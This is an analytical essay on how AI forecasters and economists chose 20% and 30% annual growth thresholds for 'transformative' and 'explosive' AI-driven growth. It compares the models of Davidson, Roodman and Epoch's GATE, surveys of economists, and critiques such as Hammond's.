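World population doubled between 1973 and 2021, growing about 1.5% a year. If it doesn't double again before 2100, it will grow less than 0.9% a year on average for the rest of the century. If income per person kept growing at the same rate, a fall in population growth from 1.5% to 0.8% would lower world economic growth by 0.7 points, so ten times world economic growth would fall by seven points.

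Catch-up growth should shrink as well, because countries that have adopted the frontier's technology have less left to copy. Davidson reports that, for both reasons, many economists expect rising frontier income to be the main source of world growth up to 2100. If population growth and catch-up growth both stopped, the world economy would grow at the frontier rate of 2%, and "tenfold" would mean 20% on either measure. The two ways of weighting countries would also give more similar results, since the gap between them comes mainly from poorer countries having grown faster.

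The frontier rate may fall too. Davidson gave about 75% probability to theories in which recent growth in income ultimately came from a growing population. In these theories, each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. As population growth slows, so does growth in the number of researchers and in income. Largely for this reason, Davidson thought it quite possible that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only every 50 years, which is growth of about 1.4% a year. Ten times that rate would be 14%, less than half of his threshold.

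Under a rule of "ten times the current rate", a stagnating economy makes it easier for AI to qualify as transformative. A fixed 30% threshold avoids this problem and lets people compare forecasts made in different decades. But if baseline growth falls to 1.4%, the fixed threshold will be more than twenty times the baseline, and its connection to the industrial revolution will be weak.

### The advantages of the higher number

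Davidson was testing whether economics gave good grounds to dismiss Cotra's forecast, which made the top of her range the safer choice. An economy that grows by more than 30% also grows by more than 20%, so if he could show a 10% chance of growth above 30%, the chance of growth above 20% had to be at least 10%. But if he had found 30% growth practically impossible, Cotra could have answered that her definition needed only 20%. He does not explain his choice this way, but it fits the cautious way he presents his probabilities.

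A threshold of 30% also continues the series 0.03%, 0.3%, 3% more neatly than 20% would, though this only affects presentation.

Choosing 30% also made the objection from experience harder to answer. Chinese output grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, and Besiroglu cited double-digit growth in Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as evidence that very fast growth is possible. Growth of 20% would be about twice China's rate, and 30% about three times. Neither threshold has a precedent, but anyone who thinks past growth rates are informative should find 20% noticeably less surprising.

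Davidson wrote in a footnote that 12% annual growth, the rate at which Hanson's industrial mode would settle, was not quite enough for "explosive growth" but would still be very significant.

### If growth keeps accelerating

How much the choice matters depends on what growth does after it starts to rise. In Roodman's equation, a 1% rise in output raises the growth rate g by about B percent of itself. Since output is growing at the rate g, the growth rate itself grows at the rate B × g:

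dg/dt = B × g²

It follows that 1/g falls by the same amount, B, every year. The time needed to get from a growth rate g₁ to a higher one g₂, leaving out the random shocks in Roodman's full model, is therefore

T = (1/g₁ − 1/g₂) / B

At 3% growth, 1/g is 33.3, compared with 5 at 20% and 3.3 at 30%. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B, growth takes (33.3 − 5) / 0.55, or about 52 years, to rise from 3% to 20%, and then (5 − 3.3) / 0.55, or about 3 years, to rise from 20% to 30%. The economy slightly more than doubles in those three years.

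Davidson's model behaves in much the same way. Historically, the growth rate has risen by about 40% on average each time world output doubled. A simplified version of the model starts with 3% growth in 2020 and raises the rate by exactly 40% at each doubling. Growth passes 20% after 72 years, when it jumps from 16% to 23%, and reaches 32% one doubling later, in about 2095. This is close to the median date of 2093 that Davidson got from the full model, which uses random draws.

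| Assumption | Years from 3% to 20% | Years from 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's equation, B = 0.55 (all data) | 52 | 3 |
| Roodman's equation, B = 0.18 (data before 1600 only) | 157 | 9 |
| Growth rises by 40% with each doubling of output | 72 | 3 |

A smaller B slows the rise in growth, but going from 3% to 20% always takes 17 times as long as going from 20% to 30%, so nearly all the uncertainty about dates lies in the first rise. Davidson's 80% range for the first year of 30% growth in Roodman's model runs from 2034 to 2065. Lowering the threshold to 20% would bring the median forward only from 2043 to about 2040.

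### If growth rises once and settles

Many economists explain the industrial revolution as a single transition. Davidson gives the example of a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott. In the model, production at first depends heavily on land, which is fixed in supply, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. Once technology is good enough, firms find it profitable to switch to methods that need little land. Growth rises with the switch but doesn't tend to keep rising afterward. If AI caused another transition of this kind, growth might settle at 20% and never reach 30%.

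A model that Hanson published in 2001 shows how close together the conditions for the two rates can be. Davidson gives its long-run growth rate, for a constant number of human workers, as

g = a × m / (1 − a)

where a is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital, and m is the yearly rate at which technology makes machines more productive. Automation raises a, because machines take over work that people did for wages. Suppose that capital starts with a third of income and workers have the rest, and that m is 6%. Growth is then 3%. If machines take over 65% of the work, measured by its share of wages, a rises to about 0.77 and growth settles at 20%. If they take over 75%, a rises to 0.83 and growth settles at 30%. In this model growth stays at its new level until people automate more work. Whether the world passes Davidson's threshold would depend on whether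 machines could do two thirds or three quarters of human work, and nobody can forecast AI's abilities that finely.

Even growth that accelerates for a time has to level off. Davidson considers an economy in which machines do all the work and technology has reached the limits that physics sets. Output is then a fixed multiple A of the stock of machines. If people reinvest a share s of output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at the constant rate

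g = s × A − d

With s at 25% and d at 5%, 20% growth requires machines worth $100 to produce $100 of output a year, and 30% growth requires them to produce $140. He thought the final rate could be very high, but no one knows the value of A at the physical limit, so the formula cannot show whether growth would end up above or below either threshold.

Growth could also peak between the two thresholds and then fall. Davidson describes a future in which machines do everything except care for people. Human care is a small share of spending at first, so overall growth mostly reflects the rapid growth of everything else. As other goods become cheap, care takes up a growing share of spending, and overall growth slows towards the pace at which care improves. The height of the peak depends on how quickly the other work is automated and how fast people build machines. A peak of 25% would be a tenfold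 acceleration from Clancy's baseline but would fall short of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

Davidson's own probabilities give a rough idea of how likely such in-between outcomes are. He gave about an 8% chance that income per person would grow by more than 5% a year for over 20 years without ever becoming explosive. Most of this comes from the possibility that AI has a strong tendency to cause explosive growth but an unforeseen bottleneck stops it after growth has passed 5%:

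0.45 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.07

He calculated this figure in the same way as his estimate for explosive growth, but replaced the 75% chance of no bottleneck with the 25% chance of one, and multiplied by an 80% chance that the bottleneck takes effect only above 5% growth. He did not say where between 5% and 30% the growth rate would level off. If all levels in between are equally likely, it levels off above 20% in two fifths of these cases. Lowering the threshold to 20% would then raise his estimate of explosive growth from about 30% to about 33%. That difference is negligible compared with the range of 15 to 60% that he allowed for the estimate.

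The difference is larger for people who expect AI to speed up growth without setting off a runaway feedback loop. Clancy, who counted growth of 20% or more as explosive, gave it a 10 to 20% chance, with most of that probability close to the 20% threshold. The same beliefs would imply a much smaller probability under Davidson's 30% threshold.

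## 2022 to 2026: how later models, surveys and forecasts used the thresholds

After 2021 the 30% threshold spread mainly through Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed about a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth, which they defined as a year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes recoveries from a collapse, which Davidson's definition could count as explosive growth. For example, if a war cut world output by a quarter and the economy recovered within a year, output would grow by 33% in that year but only return to its earlier level.

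The only reason they give for choosing 30% is that it agrees with earlier definitions, such as Davidson's. But they describe it as an order of magnitude above growth in "today's frontier economies", which was not Davidson's baseline. Epoch AI's own summary, *Explosive Growth from AI*, is more definite and calls 30% a tenfold increase over growth in those economies. Frontier growth is about 2% a year, so 30% is a fifteenfold increase.

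Their simplest model shows how little weight the exact line can bear. Technology stays fixed, and people invest part of their income in ordinary machines and in AI systems that each do one worker's job. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost in dollars of one AI worker and s is the share of income that people save. From hardware prices and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, they put c at about $15,000. The condition then requires a saving rate of about 20%, which is normal for Western countries and low for East Asia. In this model growth is proportional to the saving rate, so 20% growth would need people to save only 13%. It also falls as AI workers become more expensive. At $30,000 each, with saving still at 20%, the economy would grow by about 18% a year. Doubling one very uncertain cost is therefore enough to take growth from Davidson's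 threshold to below the bottom of Cotra's range.

### The same odds for two different thresholds

A few months earlier, in his debate with Matt Clancy, Besiroglu had used the tenfold definition, which Clancy read as growth of at least 20% a year for a decade. The review's definition requires faster growth, 30%, but for only one year.

Besiroglu gave nearly the same odds under both definitions of explosive growth. At the start of the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu gave an 80% chance that AI able to do most human work would arrive this century, and a 65% chance that explosive growth would follow if it did, for a combined chance of 52%. The review, written with Ege Erdil, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Either the two definitions are equally hard to meet, or the odds were too rough to reflect the difference. By the end of the debate,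 Besiroglu was recommending any probability of explosive growth between 25% and 75%, given that the AI arrives, which favours the second explanation.

Clancy, an economist and then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, was using a 20% threshold two years after the organisation published Davidson's report. Open Philanthropy had also supported Epoch's review, and Davidson was among those who commented on it. The later use of 30% is therefore only weak evidence that other researchers had examined the number and found it sound.

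### Tenfold growth as the result of a model

Some later economists found a roughly tenfold increase in growth when they modelled automation, rather than choosing it as a threshold. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take over all human tasks within 20 years. Growth rises roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%. The growth figures imply a starting rate of 1.8%, which matches the long-run growth of American income per person. If full automation takes only five years, output doubles every four years, which is almost exactly Cotra's condition for transformative AI.

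Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), released in 2025, links spending on chips and AI research to the share of work that AI can do, and that share to output. With its standard settings, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035. Its developers compared the results with recent world growth of about 3%, so 30% is a tenfold increase here. Across different settings, peak growth ranges from 2 to 20 times the recent average, or about 6% to 60%.

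Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call 30% the "strict bar" for explosive growth and give no further reason for it. They report that growth may pass 20% when AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, but that 30% growth requires AI to do between 50 and 70% of them. If AI stalled at 40% of tasks, growth would pass 20% but perhaps never reach 30%. The choice of threshold therefore matters more in GATE than in Roodman's equation, where an economy goes from 20 to 30% growth within a few years.

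Potlogea and Ho do not take these results literally. GATE's standard settings gave growth of 23% in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. The model also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion commitment that they cite for OpenAI's Stargate project. They therefore added three obstacles:

- AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
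- Investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do.
- People who lose their work to AI cannot move to other tasks.

With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, which is about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still passes 30% around the point of full automation. The authors recommend moderate confidence and object to giving explosive growth this century less than a 1% chance or more than a 99% chance.

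Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, did not treat its main result as his own forecast. Cunningham quotes him as saying that he did not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years, and that his timeline for such growth was longer.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the factor of ten to technological progress instead of GDP. They argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They count new technologies, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as progress, and do not convert this into a rate of economic growth.

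Stating the speed-up in units of time avoids the argument over baselines, because progress ten times as fast fits a century into a decade whether the usual growth rate is 2% or 3%. The baseline matters again when the speed-up is converted into output growth. Fitting a century of 2% growth into ten years requires growth of 22% a year, and a century of 3% growth requires 34%.

They also measured time because they worried that people and institutions would not speed up along with technology. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within the decade after 1925. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. In another version, technology advances at its historical pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. GDP growth would be a poor measure of this problem, because a government could face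 dangerous new weapons long before those weapons had much effect on output.

Their case for a speed-up also rests on estimates of research effort rather than on the history of growth. They estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the AI contribution is as large as the human one, total research effort would grow much faster. This is a new reason to expect rapid change, but the round figure of a century of progress in a decade fits the data no better than tenfold growth does, and they say it may be too low.

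For a date, they cite a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about the first general AI system. The system must pass tests of reasoning and robotics, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person, but economic growth is not one of the criteria. In February 2025 the forecasters' combined answer was mid-2030.

### Interest rates as a test

Economists have also used explosive growth to ask what financial markets expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish do this in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that market prices reflect what investors collectively know. They argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, inflation-adjusted interest rates would already be high, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead in a few years. Since these rates were low on loans of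 30 to 50 years, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong.

A standard formula shows the size of the effect:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and σ measures how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%.

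*VIP Basil Halperin*, a summary of Halperin's research, gives the growth rate in the argument as 30% a year or more, which is Davidson's threshold. Under the formula, 30% growth would mean a real interest rate of 31%, and 20% growth would mean 21%. Long-term rates were far below both figures, so the argument would work equally well with the 20% threshold.

The formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which households differ, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his abstract. In the model, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Maresca calls this AI transformative although growth rises five and a half times rather than tenfold. He defines the term by the work AI can do, and the 11% growth rate is a result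 of his model.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on growth expect it to be far smaller than in any of these models. Cunningham lists fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025, and in twelve of them AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth. Daron Acemoglu of MIT gave the lowest, 0.07 points a year. These forecasts mostly cover a decade and assume that AI can take over a limited share of tasks, so they do not estimate what would happen if AI could do nearly everything.

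Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did ask about that case in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey funded by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

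Respondents forecast American growth twice, first without any assumption about AI and then assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, robots can help in any home or factory, and the systems are as cheap and reliable as human workers. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth in American GDP for 2045 to 2049, among those who answered the question.

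| Group | Answers | Growth, all things considered | Growth after rapid AI progress | Range after rapid progress (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 64 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 47 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 35 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 261 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

American output grew by about 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025, so a tenfold increase in the growth rate would bring it to about 24% a year. Even the staff of AI companies and policy institutes gave a range whose middle was little more than twice the present rate.

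The rapid scenario includes robots, but is otherwise close to the program that Cotra believed would be enough for a tenfold acceleration, one able to do a remote worker's job. The median economist disagrees that such AI would be enough. Part of the disagreement may come from adoption, since Cotra assumed that people would use AI wherever it was profitable, while the survey told respondents that regulation and social norms could delay its use. But the delay would have to last at least fifteen years to explain the forecasts for the late 2040s.

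The survey provides much less information about how likely 20 or 30% growth is. Karger and colleagues asked for medians and for 10th and 90th percentiles, so an economist who gave explosive growth a 5% chance could have given the same answers as one who gave it none. When they combined the answers into a distribution, they also cut off the tails at 10% growth to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating, although some experts had forecast growth well above that limit.

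Economists seem more open to fast growth than in the 2018 survey that Davidson relied on, in which none of the 13 economists gave even a 10% chance to growth above 6%. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gives a 10% chance to growth above 7%. However, the earlier question was about world income per person and did not ask respondents to assume powerful AI.

Karger and colleagues' survey also suggested that respondents' growth forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued that forecasters differ mainly about how capable AI will become. If the survey is right, better AI systems alone will not bring forecasts of growth together.

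### Drift in the retelling

Other writers repeated the numbers but attached them to different quantities. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gave a 30% probability of explosive growth if sufficiently advanced AI was developed. Davidson's 30% already accounted for the chance, 45%, that such AI would arrive in time, and it included a small addition for other causes of growth. If the AI did arrive, he gave an 80% chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen obstacle would stop it. Together these make 60%, twice the figure that Erdil and Besiroglu report.

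Cunningham's table lists Korinek and Suh's 18% and GATE's 30% under "annual excess growth", beside estimates of what AI would add to ordinary growth. Both figures are total growth rates, so the table overstates excess growth by the two or three points that the economy would have grown anyway. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* describes a speed-up on the scale of the industrial revolution as an economy that doubles every five years or less. Doubling in five years takes only 15% annual growth, half the figure Besiroglu and Erdil had used.

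*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, suggested growth of "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns this into a scenario and sets it beside a historical trend of 2.07% a year. Another of its scenarios represents the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that growth will stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Cotra's footnote allows for such a disaster, but someone who knows only the growth threshold would miss it.

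The meaning of "transformative" has also shifted. Cotra used it for a tenfold acceleration in growth, so transformative growth was already close to explosive growth. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published an essay titled *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, which uses "transformative" for something considerably milder and quotes Clancy's doubts about applying economic models so far beyond past experience.

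### The case for a different line

In November 2023 Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, answered both Davidson and Epoch in his essay *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*. He accepted that AI would speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but could not imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

Much of Hammond's argument is about what happens when AI researchers become plentiful. In the growth theory that Erdil and Besiroglu use, output accelerates if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first, β, measures how much output rises with more machines and AI workers, and equals 1 if doubling them doubles output. The second measures how much technology improves with more research, and the best available estimate for the American economy is 0.32. Growth therefore accelerates even if β is as low as 0.69. Hammond replied that the 0.32 estimate comes from an economy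 with few researchers. With a practically unlimited supply of them, he expected the number to fall towards zero unless there was a major technological breakthrough.

He preferred the economist Thomas Philippon's account of technological progress, in which productivity rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. The growth rate therefore falls slowly as the economy gets richer. A new general-purpose technology such as electricity raises the yearly amount, and growth jumps before slowing again. If AI works this way, faster growth ends sooner, and a test that requires ten years of rapid growth would miss even a very large change.

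Hammond also questioned what 30% growth would measure. GDP counts what people pay for goods and services. If people moved into virtual worlds where they could own a thousand cars for the price of the electricity, spending on actual cars would collapse, and measured output might fall while people felt richer. Erdil and Besiroglu had partly addressed this problem by limiting their definition to the output that statistical agencies would report, provided the agencies measured new products at least as well as those in rich countries do now. This makes the threshold easier to check, but the definition still doesn't cover Hammond's example.

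Economists who work on measurement share the concern. At a conference on transformative AI at Stanford in September 2025, Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argued that GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which presents the conference papers, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe transformative AI by what it can do and give no growth threshold. They borrow Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center". In one of the papers, Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's work in 2021, again argues that experiments, regulators and slow adoption would hold back progress even with unlimited machine intelligence.

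*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets a threshold of productivity growth at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If that average is about 1.5% a year, the rate that the US Congressional Budget Office projects for output per worker, the threshold is 4.5 to 7.5% a year. The extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has a similar growth rate, with GDP 32% higher by 2030, or about 7% a year over four years. Davidson's 30% threshold requires nearly the same total rise in a single year.

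A threshold of 4.5 to 7.5% suits economists who study wages, taxes and the movement of workers between jobs, because growth at that rate would disrupt all three and would be new for a frontier country. But this threshold loses the comparison with the industrial revolution, and several Asian countries have grown faster than that for decades without changing the course of world history. A threefold acceleration is probably too low a threshold for Open Philanthropy's original purpose of picking out the few developments that matter most over the long run.

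Researchers at Epoch have not specifically defended 30% against lower thresholds. They have answered critics by arguing that large accelerations are hard to avoid in standard models, and Potlogea and Ho found it hard to see how confident sceptics could justify their view. Erdil and Besiroglu respond to Hammond's claim that institutions could not survive such a pace by arguing that governments have strong reasons to allow profitable AI, and that blocking it would take lasting global cooperation. They also point to China's decades of growth at about 10%. Hammond replied that China started from a much lower base. He compared frontier growth of 30% to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds, when passengers can survive only a jump from 0 to 60.

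### The original definitions since 2021

Coefficient Giving still has Davidson's report on its website, with the definition of more than 30% growth a year unchanged. The page has a note that the report dates from the organisation's time as Open Philanthropy and that some unspecified content may be outdated. The note is not a withdrawal or a new endorsement of the 30% figure.

The organisation's later work mostly uses neither threshold. Its 2024 guide describes transformative AI by comparison with human intelligence, and the 2026 survey it funded lets each respondent name a growth rate. The survey needs no threshold because it collects the forecasts themselves, and anyone can check how many respondents expect growth of 7%, 20% or 30%.
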